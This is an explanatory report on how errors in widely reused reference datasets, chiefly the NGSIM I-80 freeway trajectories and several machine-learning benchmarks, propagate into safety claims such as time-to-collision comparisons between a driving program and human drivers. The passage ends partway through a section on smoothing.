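# Errors in widely reused reference datasets and the safety claims built on them

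## What is a reference dataset, and how can an error in it reach a safety claim?

A reference dataset is a collection of data that many researchers treat as correct and use to build, tune or evaluate their systems. Road-safety research and machine learning both depend on a small number of these datasets, and researchers have found errors in several of the most popular ones. Those errors can carry over into published claims that a system is safe.

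For example, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* that a computer program controlling a car's speed follows the vehicle ahead more safely than people do. The human drivers came within five seconds of a collision in nearly 35% of the recorded episodes, compared with about 8% for the program.

The human figure in that comparison comes from video of a stretch of the I-80 freeway in Emeryville, California, filmed on 13 April 2005. Software converted the video into positions for each vehicle, ten per second. Other researchers later repaired the positions, and Zhu and colleagues used the repaired version. If the repaired positions still show vehicles closer together than they were, or closing in faster than they did, then the 35% is too high and the program's advantage over people is smaller than reported.

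### The vocabulary

The I-80 recordings come from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US Federal Highway Administration programme that released vehicle trajectories filmed in 2005 and 2006. A trajectory is a vehicle's recorded position over time. Analysts use trajectories to calculate speed, acceleration and time-to-collision (TTC), the danger measure in the example. TTC is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the rear one is gaining. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 4 metres per second has a TTC of 5 seconds.

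In machine learning, the data usually consist of items with labels. An item might be a photograph or an exam question, and its label is the recorded category or answer. Developers split the items into one part for training a model and another, the test set, for measuring how often the trained model is right (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). A benchmark is a test that a whole field uses to compare models.

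Ground truth means the values or labels against which people judge a measurement or a model's output. Somebody has to measure or decide these values and labels, so they are not certain. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) needed ground truth for vehicles they had filmed from a helicopter. They went through the video by hand and noted the frame in which each vehicle passed a fixed point, which gave them a ground truth accurate to about a thirtieth of a second and 0.3 metres.

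Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when someone perturbs its inputs or takes them from a different source, such as another make of camera. A safety claim is a statement that a system is acceptably safe, or safer than some alternative, in a given setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long presented such claims as "safety cases". Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the practice to AI in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Their safety cases contain a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two.

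Specialists in measurement use "reference data" more strictly than most fields do. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, reserves the term for data from an identified source that someone has "critically evaluated, and verified for accuracy". NGSIM, a dataset of vehicle trajectories, gained its status for other reasons: it was free, and *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) called the amount of data unique in the history of traffic research. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) reports that within a decade NGSIM had become the "de facto standard" behind most empirical advances in traffic flow theory. Reuse is also common in machine learning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues,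 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some items from earlier benchmarks, along with any mistakes in them.

### Five roles in a safety claim

Reference data can enter a safety claim as training data, the source of a model's calibrated parameters, the source of a danger threshold, the human baseline, or the answer key. The effect of an error depends on which of these roles the data has.

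Zhu and colleagues trained their program on NGSIM's car-following episodes from I-80. An error in training data becomes part of what the system learns. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public set of trajectories recorded by the sensors of Waymo's self-driving cars, contains too little abrupt braking compared with helicopter video from Zhang and colleagues. They suspect that the cause is the software that smooths the recordings before release. A program trained on smoothed recordings will predict gentler traffic than actually occurs. Scattered errors in training data do less harm, because a model trained on many examples can partly average them out.

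Calibration means adjusting a formula until its output matches the recordings. Traffic engineers describe a driver with a car-following model, an equation with a few adjustable numbers such as the preferred gap and the strongest comfortable braking. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) gives values for those numbers from repaired I-80 trajectories. Errors in the trajectories shift the values. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) reports that errors in the original NGSIM data significantly affect calibration, most of all for the less robust models. Errors that reach a safety claim this way are hard to trace, because a safety engineer who takes the preferred gap from a published table and uses it in a simulation may never open the NGSIM files.

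Published limits for the TTC below which driving counts as unsafe range from 1.5 to 5 seconds, so Zhu and colleagues derived their own danger threshold from NGSIM. They set it at 7 seconds because a tenth of the recorded TTCs fell below that value. During training, they penalised the program whenever its TTC fell below the threshold. If measurement errors add false low TTCs to the record, the threshold derived this way is too low, and the penalty starts later than it should.

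The human baseline is the measured behaviour of people with which a system's safety is compared, 35% in the example. Falsely low TTCs make people look more dangerous than they are, which makes the program look safer by comparison. Through the threshold, the same false values would also have trained the program to be less careful, which counts against it. The direction of an error in the data therefore doesn't determine the direction of the error in the claim, and someone has to work it out for each study. Lee and colleagues observe that evaluators of AI systems often have no stable ground truth and argue instead that a system is "no worse than baseline", where the baseline is an existing human or automated system that nobody formally certified.

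An answer key is the set of labels that decides which outputs count as correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. A wrong label lowers a model's score when the model answers correctly and raises it when the model makes the same mistake as the labeller. On a reliability test, a score that is too low makes the model look less reliable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. But on a test for a dangerous ability, it makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

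### Random and systematic error

JCGM defines random measurement error as the part that varies unpredictably when a measurement is repeated, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. The average of the random error over infinitely many repetitions is generally assumed to be zero. If each measurement has the same systematic error *b* and a random error with standard deviation *σ*, the average of *n* independent measurements is off by *b* plus a random error with standard deviation *σ*/√*n*. Taking more measurements therefore reduces only the random error.

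The helicopter study gives real values for both. Zhang and colleagues checked 60 of their computer-tracked travel distances against the hand-marked ground truth. Along the road, the tracked distances were off by 0.28 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres. If those figures are accurate, averaging 6,000 such distances would reduce the random error to between one and two centimetres, but the average would still be off by 28 centimetres.

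NGSIM has a systematic error. Coifman went back to the original video and found wrong scale factors in the formulas that convert points in the camera image into points on the road. A wrong scale factor stretches or shrinks every distance calculated with it, however many vehicles are recorded. Label errors can also be systematic. People mistake a tiger for a cheetah far more often than for a CD player, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that most label noise in common benchmarks is systematic in this sense. A benchmark ten times the size, labelled in the same way, would contain about the same share of wrong labels.

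A known systematic error is fairly easy to correct. Finding one usually requires something outside the dataset, such as the original video or an independent measurement, because data that are all off in the same direction can still be consistent with each other.

Random errors average out when we estimate a mean, but not when we count extreme cases, and this matters a great deal for safety figures. Grellety and Golden (2016) showed this in *The Effect of Random Error on Diagnostic Accuracy*, using simulated surveys of malnourished children. Doctors diagnose malnutrition when a child's measurements fall below a cut-off. Far more children are a little above the cut-off than below it, so random errors push more healthy children below it than they lift malnourished children above it. If random error widens a bell curve by a fifth, the share lying more than two of the original standard deviations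 below the mean rises from 2.3% to 4.8%. A bigger survey would estimate the 4.8% more precisely but would not correct it. The share of TTCs under five seconds also depends on a cut-off, so even random noise in the positions could inflate it.

### Faults that are not errors in the data

A dataset without errors can still support a false safety claim if it is unrepresentative. The I-80 trajectories cover three 15-minute periods of one afternoon, which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes as the build-up of congestion and then full congestion. However accurately they were measured, they would not be evidence about an empty road at night. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), which has contained the same driving scenes since 2021. They write that "even if WOMD trajectories were perfectly measured", they would show an outdated generation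 of self-driving software.

Test items can also leak into a model's training data, which is called contamination. The model may then recall answers that it could not have worked out. Contamination can raise a score, and it often occurs alongside wrong answer keys, which can lower it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports both faults in a standard test of software repair, a skill that the company tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of those, or about one in six of all the problems in the benchmark, the automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

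A test may also measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in it in nearly every benchmark they reviewed. For example, they judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people treat the score as a measure of general logical reasoning. TTC raises a similar question, since a driver can follow closely and attentively for years without a crash.

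Distinguishing these faults matters in practice because they need different repairs. A leaked test needs new, unseen items even if its labels have been corrected, and those new items still need correct answers.

### Dependent results and overturned results

A dependent result is a published result that uses data from a flawed reference dataset, whether or not anyone has shown the result to be wrong. Serious errors in the dataset weaken the support for a dependent result but don't overturn it. To overturn it, someone has to repeat the analysis with corrected or independent data and reach a different conclusion. Until then, nobody knows how much of the result would hold up.

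Sometimes a result holds up after errors in its dataset are corrected. Every published ranking of models on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets depended on their labels. Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the wrong labels and compared well-known models again, and the relative rankings did not change. The Waymo case is at an earlier stage. Zhang and colleagues write that models calibrated only on that dataset "may" underestimate the risk and variability of real driving, but they do not re-run any published model to check.

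The claim that the driving program is safer than people is also a dependent result. Zhu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the published NGSIM numbers, and Coifman and Li concluded that no cleaning of those numbers could correct their errors. That is a good reason to doubt the 35% figure for human drivers, but it does not by itself refute the comparison. Even if the true human figure were 20%, far below the published one, the program's would still be lower, provided that its 8% was correct. However, the 8% also depends on NGSIM, because in the simulation the program drove behind vehicles from the same recordings.

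## What is wrong with the NGSIM trajectories?

Most of the errors in NGSIM arose when software turned video into positions on the road. Some are random noise, but the more troublesome ones are systematic. At certain points along the freeway, the software shifted every vehicle's recorded position forward by a distance the vehicle had not travelled. Researchers described the first symptoms in 2008 but did not trace the main causes to the cameras until the 2020s.

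### How the programme made the data

FHWA launched NGSIM to improve traffic simulators, which engineers use to test a new toll lane or signal timing before introducing it. According to FHWA's *NGSIM Overview*, the simulators of the time had gaps that could make their results inaccurate. Developers needed records of how real drivers accelerate, brake and change lanes from moment to moment.

The programme's researchers filmed two freeways, I-80 in Emeryville and US 101 in Los Angeles, and two city streets, Lankershim Boulevard in Los Angeles and Peachtree Street in Atlanta. The files give each vehicle's length and type, and its position, speed and acceleration ten times a second. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting's *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* lists 5,648 trajectories for I-80, along about 500 metres of road, and 6,101 for US 101, along 640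 metres. Each freeway dataset covers 45 minutes. The team also released an earlier trial recording, made at I-80 in December 2003, as the Prototype Dataset.

At I-80, seven cameras stood on the roof of a 30-storey building beside the freeway (Coifman and Li, 2024, *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras*). A single camera could not have shown that much road in enough detail. Camera 4 looked straight down, cameras 1 to 3 filmed vehicles approaching the building, and cameras 5 to 7 filmed them driving away.

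The team joined the seven views in two steps. It first projected each slanted view onto the ground with a homography, a formula that matches every point in a camera image to a point on a flat surface. It then cropped the flattened views so that each would begin exactly where the previous one ended. Both steps had to be accurate to within centimetres, because a vehicle's speed and acceleration are calculated from small differences between successive positions.

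A homography is also correct only for points on the road surface. The roof of a truck is several metres above the road, so the projection places it too far from the camera. This error grows as the truck drives away from the building, which makes the top of the truck seem to move faster than the truck itself.

FHWA's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), a fact sheet for users, called the NGSIM datasets "the most detailed and accurate field data collected to date" for traffic simulation. It mentioned that researchers outside the programme were already using the I-80 data for "advanced safety applications", among other topics. The claim about detail was fair. Most earlier traffic data came from detectors in the road, which register each vehicle at a single spot, whereas NGSIM tracked every vehicle together with its neighbours over half a kilometre. The claim about accuracy was harder to check,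 but FHWA had released the raw and processed video along with the trajectories, so anyone who doubted the trajectories could compare them with the video.

### The first warnings

Few people looked at first. The early critics worked from the released numbers, and they found values that no real traffic could produce.

In 2008 Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of the accelerations in the Prototype Dataset were above 3 metres per second squared or below −3. A car accelerating at 3 metres per second squared would reach 100 km/h from standstill in about nine seconds, which is fast for a crowded freeway. One driver appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the later I-80 and US 101 datasets, only about 10% of accelerations were beyond the same limits, but the recorded speeds clustered at values about 0.7 metres per second apart. Ordinary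 rounding could not explain this, since speeds between those values also occurred. Thiemann and colleagues suspected that some processing step before the release had created the clusters.

They smoothed the data to correct both faults. Their filter replaces each value with a weighted average of the values shortly before and after it, over a longer period for accelerations than for positions. They chose its settings by assuming that the errors are independent of one another and scatter evenly around the true position. Averaging does not remove errors that push many successive positions in the same direction.

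*On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* (Punzo, Borzacchiello and Ciuffo, 2011) describes a set of tests for trajectory data and applies them to all the NGSIM datasets. Some tests check a single vehicle, such as whether its acceleration changes faster than a car's can. Others compare a vehicle with the one ahead of it. A later talk, *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014), reports that these comparisons found physically impossible spacing in between 4.0% and 12.4% of leader-follower pairs.

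The overlapping cars were a more serious problem than the noisy accelerations, which could be explained by small position errors that grow when software calculates acceleration from them. When the front of one car is inside the car ahead, at least one of the two positions must be wrong, and by enough to matter to anyone who studies how closely people follow each other.

Two years later Montanino and Punzo (2013), in *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory*, wrote that measurement errors had "massively affected" the data and would make them unusable for any study of traffic flow unless researchers accounted for the errors. They also objected to smoothing, the usual remedy, because it spreads out the effects of an error without removing its cause. For example, if a recorded position jumps forward by three metres between two frames, smoothing turns the jump into a second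 or so of hard acceleration followed by hard braking, which looks more like driving than the jump did but never happened.

Their alternative was reconstruction, which rebuilds the worst stretches of a trajectory. The method first deletes the points that imply impossible accelerations. It then fills each hole with a new stretch that has to cover the same distance in the same time, stay within what a car can physically do, and keep a possible gap to the vehicle ahead. Filters before and after this step remove smaller disturbances.

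The last requirement was laborious to meet, because moving one vehicle to correct its gap can spoil the gap of the vehicle behind it. Vehicles also change lanes, so the corrections in one lane depend on those in the next. Punzo showed a case in which 53 vehicles depended on one another in a circle.

Montanino and Punzo released a reconstructed version of the first I-80 period, from 4:00 to 4:15 p.m. Punzo compared it with the original, which had needed extensive repair. In the original, 13% of the accelerations were above 3 metres per second squared, and another 7% were braking harder than 5. About 4% of the vehicles exceeded 110 km/h, even though traffic was building up to a jam. In 7% of cases, the smallest gap to the vehicle ahead was below zero.

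Most researchers kept using the data without filtering it. Punzo searched for journal articles since 2012 that used NGSIM trajectories and found 19, of which 5 had filtered the data in any way. Among the 11 studies of car-following, which examine the gap between vehicles, only 2 had done so.

### What the video shows

All of these tests check for unreasonable values, so they cannot find an error that looks reasonable, as *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories* (Coifman and Li, 2022) points out. For example, a truck recorded four metres too far forward passes every check if its recorded speed is plausible.

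Coifman and Li went back to the video for their 2017 critique. In the processed video that FHWA released, a pink box marks where the software placed each vehicle. They verified that the boxes match the released trajectories, so a tracking error is visible on screen as a box drifting away from its vehicle.

Their 2022 paper measures one such drift. Along 80 metres of road in camera 6, the released trajectory of a truck strayed from its real position by between 1.2 metres in one direction and 7.3 metres in the other. One truck is not enough to establish how common errors of that size are, but it shows how large an error can go unnoticed, because hundreds of studies had already used the dataset. Part of the reason is that researchers usually plot trajectories as lines on a graph covering hundreds of metres, where an error of a metre or so is invisible.

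The 2022 paper also revealed that the camera views overlap. NGSIM's researchers believed that each view began exactly where the previous one ended, but in fact nearly every pair shows the same short piece of road twice. Take cameras 5 and 6, which share 1.5 metres. When a car reaches the end of camera 5's view, it is already 1.5 metres into camera 6's. The NGSIM coordinates put the start of camera 6 at the end of camera 5, so the record moves the car forward by 1.5 metres that it did not drive. Coifman and Li measured the overlap at all six boundaries in each of the six lanes:

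| Boundary between cameras | Road counted twice (range over the six lanes) |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.2–3.7 m |
| 2 and 3 | 1.1–1.2 m |
| 3 and 4 | 2.1–2.6 m |
| 4 and 5 | 1.1–1.8 m |
| 5 and 6 | 1.5 m |
| 6 and 7 | 2.1 m |

Added up, this comes to about 12 metres in each lane, on a road of about 500.

The extra distance appears in the data as false speed. Coifman and Li divided the road into one-foot sections and took the median speed of all the vehicles in each. In most lanes, the median speed in the original data rises sharply near the camera boundaries and falls again after them, and the median acceleration has similar peaks. Drivers had no reason to speed up at the six places where one camera's view ended, and random errors would largely cancel in a median over hundreds of vehicles, so the peaks must come from a systematic error.

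When one vehicle follows another across the boundary, the double counting makes the leader jump ahead first, so the recorded gap is temporarily too wide. Then the follower crosses and seems to rush up behind the leader.

Coifman and Li found the scale errors partly by luck, while testing a method for measuring overlaps. Its results drifted in a regular way as they excluded more of the road near a boundary. The drift was similar in every lane, which suggested that the cameras were the cause. NGSIM's documentation gives all the cameras the same scale, but the correction factors that best removed the drift ranged from 0.97 to 1.05, depending on the lane and the pair of cameras. With a factor of 1.03, 100 metres in one camera's coordinates corresponds to 103 metres in its neighbour's, so a car at constant speed would seem to change speed by 3% when it passed from one to the other.

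The aerial photo that came with the dataset may be part of the explanation. Fitting a homography requires landmarks visible in both the camera image and a map or photo. In this photo, a large shadow hides much of the road below cameras 4 and 5, and the painted lane lines, which are clear in the video, do not show up at all. Coifman and Li replaced the photo with a Google Earth image from May 2007 and recalculated the homographies. Almost all lane markings then fell within 0.3 metres of their positions in the new image, and the drift disappeared.

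A third fault is that some stretches of the original trajectories have exactly constant speed, joined by abrupt changes. Coifman and Li reported these stretches for camera 6 in 2017 and later found them in data from other cameras. They may well explain the "preferred" speeds that Thiemann and colleagues had noticed, although neither group has shown that the cause is the same. Drivers in stop-and-go traffic constantly make small adjustments to their speed, which are missing from these stretches. A filter that removes noise cannot restore them.

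Finally, some vehicles are absent. NGSIM dropped vehicles that were already in the study area when recording began or still there when it ended. When Coifman and Li tracked everything visible in the first I-80 period, they added 472 vehicles to the original 2,034, an increase of 23%. The omission doesn't affect the recorded positions, but the first recorded vehicle in each lane was following a vehicle that is not in the data. Any study that needs the gap to the vehicle ahead therefore has to leave those drivers out or will get their gaps wrong.

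### Can anyone repair the published numbers?

Both groups of critics agree that nobody should use the original files as they are. They disagree about whether calculation alone can put them right. The title of Montanino and Punzo's 2013 paper promises to make the data "usable". Coifman and Li, who had already ruled out cleaning in 2017, chose re-extraction instead, which means measuring the trajectories again from the video. (The disagreement seems to be a civil one. Punzo was the associate editor for their 2022 paper.)

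The first reason to reconstruct the data is to remove impossible values, such as trajectories that run through the car ahead. This matters to researchers fitting car-following models. Punzo remarked that such a fit was not possible on the original data without "tricks" to get around the negative gaps.

Punzo and his colleagues also tested how much the repair matters in practice. They fitted a standard car-following model and a standard lane-changing model to about 2,000 vehicles, once with the original trajectories and once with the reconstructed ones. They then simulated the same traffic with each set of fitted values. The repair made no significant difference to the values for car-following, but it did change those for lane-changing. The simulated traffic jams differed less than Punzo had expected from the size of the errors, and the version based on reconstructed data was slightly closer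 to the measured traffic. His explanation is that the sudden jumps in the data have little influence on the fit because the car-following model cannot reproduce them.

This is somewhat reassuring about noise, but in a 2008 experiment that Punzo cites, Ossen and Hoogendoorn used synthetic data with random noise and found that the errors significantly affected the calibration of car-following models. Punzo tested only one car-following model, and others may be more sensitive.

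More importantly for the dispute, his test compares two versions of the same published numbers, so it cannot detect an error that both contain. Reconstructing a damaged stretch of a trajectory preserves the distance covered across it. If that stretch lies at the boundary between cameras 1 and 2, the distance includes more than three metres of road that the software counted twice, so the reconstructed trajectory will be smooth and physically possible but still more than three metres too long. The wrong scale factors also survive, since a speed that is 3% too high is still plausible. Agreement between the original and the reconstructed data is therefore no evidence that either is close to the real motion.

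Punzo reports that the reconstruction changed positions by 0.035 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.52 metres. Typical changes were therefore around half a metre, while the false jumps at the camera boundaries are between one and four metres. Successive changes were also correlated, which is a problem for simpler filters that assume independent errors.

Coifman and Li have more direct evidence, because they compare the trajectories with images of the vehicles. The peaks at the camera boundaries are gone in their re-extracted data. When they plot the speeds of all the vehicles in one lane, the original curves are tangled, while the new ones show a wave of braking passing from each car to the next.

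The re-extracted data also contain errors. A person traced the vehicles by hand, lane by lane and camera by camera, and the positions were accurate to only a metre or so before smoothing. At the far ends of the views from cameras 1 and 7, a single pixel covers up to 0.6 metres of road, and Coifman and Li warn that their trajectories are less reliable in the stretches that cameras 1, 2 and 7 cover. They measured only movement along the road. For vehicles in the original dataset, they kept NGSIM's sideways positions and therefore its lane-change times, so studies of lane-changing that use the new data still depend on the original tracking. For the 472 new vehicles, they recorded only the lane.

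Coifman and Li are right that cleaning cannot recover the real motion. The published positions alone are not enough to determine with any certainty where a camera's view began. Someone who has measured the overlaps and scale factors from the video should be able to partly correct the published numbers for them, and Coifman and Li suggest such adjustments for cases where nobody can redo the camera alignment. The corrected data would still lack the small speed changes that the software erased and the vehicles that it dropped.

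Whether the reconstructed data are good enough probably depends on the purpose. When Punzo averaged speeds over blocks of 10 metres and 10 seconds, he could barely see a difference between the original and reconstructed data, so noise, at least, is unlikely to distort a map of where the traffic jam was. Safety measures are more exposed to errors because they use the gap and the speeds of two particular vehicles at one moment. Zhu and colleagues used repaired trajectories of this type to compare a driving program with people. It would help to know how far the reconstructed positions are from the re-extracted ones, but Coifman and Li's 2024 comparison covers only the re-extracted data and the original files.

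### How much of NGSIM has been measured again

Coifman and Li's 2024 re-extraction covers the first of the three I-80 periods, a little under 17 minutes of video. Montanino and Punzo reconstructed the same period, so the most thoroughly examined part of NGSIM is about a third of one site. Zhang and Jin (2022) also worked from the video. In *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, they trained a neural network to pick out the vehicles and published the resulting trajectories. Their stated aim was to solve NGSIM's quality problems. Automation like this could make it practical to redo the remaining hours, which would be slow by hand.

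The other two I-80 periods probably contain the same overlaps and scale errors if the team used the same homographies throughout, because the same fixed cameras filmed them on the same afternoon. The inference is much weaker for US 101. The programme used the same tracking software there, but with eight cameras on a different building, and the overlaps at I-80 are little evidence of how well the team aligned those cameras. Our knowledge of the other sites comes from the 2011 tests, which revealed impossible values but could not show their physical causes.

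### What users find on the download page

The official description of the download mentions neither these errors nor the reconstructed and re-extracted versions, though it does link to the original videos. The catalogue record for *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*, which the U.S. Department of Transportation last modified on 2 November 2026, still describes the data as providing "the precise location of each vehicle within the study area", in the same sentence that FHWA used in its 2006 fact sheet. An older version of the record, dated 2016, has a "dataQuality" field set to "true". US agencies use that field to declare that a dataset meets their information quality guidelines.

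The nearest thing to a caution is a notice at the top of FHWA's online copy of the I-80 fact sheet. It describes the fact sheet as an archived publication that "may contain dated technical, contact, and link information". Readers are unlikely to infer from this that vehicles in the data jump forward at six places along the road.

Newer papers do not always repeat the warning. *Introduction to the Third Generation Simulation Dataset* (Ammourah, Beigi and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor to NGSIM with traffic that includes partly automated cars. Its introduction lists NGSIM among the sources of "extensive data" on how human drivers interact, without mentioning the errors. The re-extracted I-80 trajectories are available through a list of Coifman's publications at Ohio State University, but people who don't already know about them are unlikely to find them there.

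## How does a small position error become a large error in a safety measure?

A ten-centimetre position error is too small to notice on a map of a freeway, but it can distort most safety measures because they use speeds and accelerations, which analysts calculate from the differences between successive positions. A car moving through a jam at 5 metres per second covers half a metre between two NGSIM frames, so a ten-centimetre error is a fifth of the distance used to calculate its speed. The resulting noise tends to make traffic look more dangerous than it is. Smoothing reduces the noise, but heavy smoothing also removes real emergencies from the data, which makes the traffic look too safe.

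### From positions to speeds and accelerations

Suppose that software records a car's position every *d* seconds, and that each position has an independent random error with standard deviation *s*. A common way to calculate the speed at a given frame is the central difference:

speed = (next position − previous position) / 2*d*

When two independent errors combine, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add. The difference between the two positions therefore has an error variance of 2*s*², or a standard deviation of √2·*s*. Dividing this standard deviation by 2*d* gives a speed error of *s*/(√2·*d*).

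Acceleration takes three positions:

acceleration = (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / *d*²

Doubling the current position quadruples its error variance, so the total is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 times *s*², and the acceleration error is √6·*s*/*d*². Both formulas appear in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*. With a position error of 0.1 metres and ten frames per second, they give a speed error of about 0.7 metres per second and an acceleration error of 24.5 metres per second squared, which is 2.5 times gravitational acceleration. Raising the frame rate to twenty per second, with the same position error, doubles the speed error and quadruples the acceleration error.

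*Smoothing and Imputation of Longitudinal Vehicle Trajectory Data* (Fan, 2023) gives a worst case for NGSIM. If two successive positions are each wrong by 1.2 metres in opposite directions, the speed between them is off by 24 metres per second, and the acceleration can be off by 480 metres per second squared.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate NGSIM's actual error, because real errors are correlated between frames. Software that places a car slightly too far forward in one frame will probably do so in the next, and subtracting one position from the other cancels the error they share. If the two position errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the speed error is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.9 reduces the speed error from 0.7 metres per second to 0.2.

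The released data confirm that the example overstates the error. An acceleration error of 24.5 metres per second squared would put about 90% of recorded accelerations beyond 3 metres per second squared in either direction. Thiemann and colleagues found that about 10% exceeded that threshold in the later freeway datasets.

### Time-to-collision

A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 2 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 7.5 seconds. If the recorded closing speed is too high by 1 metre per second, the calculated TTC falls to 5 seconds, and if it is too low by the same amount, the TTC rises to 15 seconds.

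An error of that size would be ordinary in the ten-centimetre example. Closing speed is the difference between two cars' speeds, so its error is √2 × 0.7, or 1 metre per second, and about a third of frames would have a larger error. The error in the gap matters much less, because it is 0.14 metres and changes the TTC by less than a tenth of a second.

The two wrong values, 5 and 15, average 10 rather than 7.5. Averaging many TTCs therefore doesn't recover the true one, even if the closing speeds are right on average. Some analysts average the inverse, closing speed divided by gap, because equal and opposite errors in closing speed then cancel.

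Noise can also produce a TTC where there is no danger. A driver who stays 5 metres behind the car ahead at exactly the same speed is not on a collision course. With a closing-speed error of 1 metre per second, the recording would still show a TTC below 5 seconds in about 16% of frames.

### Minima, counts and rare extremes

Safety studies often describe an encounter between two vehicles by its lowest time to collision (TTC), since the most dangerous moment matters most. Using the minimum worsens the effect of noise, because noise lowers the minimum more often than it raises it. An error that makes one harmless frame look dangerous can set the minimum for the whole encounter. An error that makes a frame look too safe usually changes nothing, because the minimum comes from some other frame.

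A driver follows 15 metres behind another car for ten seconds, again at exactly the same speed, and is recorded in 100 frames. The largest of 100 independent errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, which here means a false closing speed of 2.5 metres per second and a lowest TTC of about 6 seconds. If the same driving continued for 100 seconds, the largest error would be about 3.2 standard deviations and the lowest TTC would fall below 5 seconds. The driving is no more dangerous, but the longer recording is more likely to contain a large error.

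The average closing speed over the same ten seconds would typically be off by only one or two centimetres per second, because the errors in nearly all the intermediate positions cancel.

An analyst can limit the problem by using a low percentile instead of the minimum. The 15th percentile of a ten-second encounter ignores roughly the 15 lowest values. That removes most isolated errors, but it would also remove a real near miss that lasted one second. Analysts have no settled convention for such choices. *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis* describes competing indicators and concludes that the definition of a dangerous traffic event lags behind the techniques for measuring trajectories.

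Counting the cases below a threshold leads to a similar bias, as it did in Grellety and Golden's malnutrition surveys. The relative error is larger for rarer events. If noise widens a bell curve by a fifth, the share of cases more than two of the original standard deviations below the mean roughly doubles, but the share beyond three grows by a factor of 4.6 and beyond four by a factor of more than 13. This is a problem for extrapolating from the most extreme near misses to an expected number of crashes, because the estimate depends on the part of the curve that noise distorts most.

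Both problems can affect a statement such as "people came within five seconds of a collision in 35% of episodes", because it depends on finding the lowest TTC in each episode and comparing it with a threshold.

### Errors that repeat

The overlap between NGSIM's cameras causes a different kind of error. If the software counts one metre of road twice, a car crossing that point at a steady 10 metres per second appears to jump forward an extra metre between two frames. Calculated by central difference, its speed is 5 metres per second too high for two frames, and its acceleration is 100 metres per second squared, followed by an equal deceleration.

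An analyst would notice those numbers and smooth them. Averaging the speeds over one second reduces the false extra speed to 1 metre per second but makes it last for a second. Averaging over four seconds reduces it to a quarter of a metre per second but makes it last for four. In both cases the error is harder to notice, but the extra speed still adds up to one metre of travel that never happened.

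The false speed raises the TTC while the leader crosses the boundary and lowers it while the follower does. If the follower really is closing at 2 metres per second from 15 metres behind, the true TTC is 7.5 seconds. With one-second smoothing, the calculated TTC is about 15 seconds during the leader's crossing and just over 5 seconds during the follower's. The two errors in closing speed roughly cancel in an average over the whole encounter, but the lowest TTC comes from the follower's crossing.

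A wrong scale factor does less damage. If one camera's coordinates stretch every distance by 3%, the gap and the closing speed are both 3% too large while both cars are in its view, so dividing one by the other still gives the correct TTC. The cars' measured speeds and braking are still 3% too high. Once the leader moves into the view of a camera with the correct scale, the errors no longer cancel. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the follower then appears to be closing at 0.6 metres per second.

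Random errors in position can also add up to a systematic error in the distance travelled, as *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy* shows. If software adds up the distances between successive recorded points, a parked car whose recorded position jitters will appear to move, because every jitter adds to the total. Independent errors of ten centimetres along and across the road would make the car appear to travel about 1.8 metres every second. For a car moving at 10 metres per second, the sideways jitter adds only about 1% to the distance. FHWA's *Data Assessment* also describes an overestimate that never shrinks as observations accumulate and is worse at low speeds. Projecting the positions onto the line of the lane can resolve this overestimate.

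NGSIM's errors also occur where real near misses are most likely. Zhang and Jin plotted the trajectories back onto images made from the video and found faults at almost every shockwave, the moving front at which drivers in a jam have to brake. They judge that statistical filtering improves such data only marginally.

### When smoothing hides the danger

Thiemann and colleagues smoothed the accelerations using weights that decline exponentially with a time constant of 4 seconds. They chose 4 seconds because a longer time constant barely reduced the spread of the accelerations any further, which suggested that most of the noise was gone. They acknowledged that the filter also smooths the real accelerations a little.

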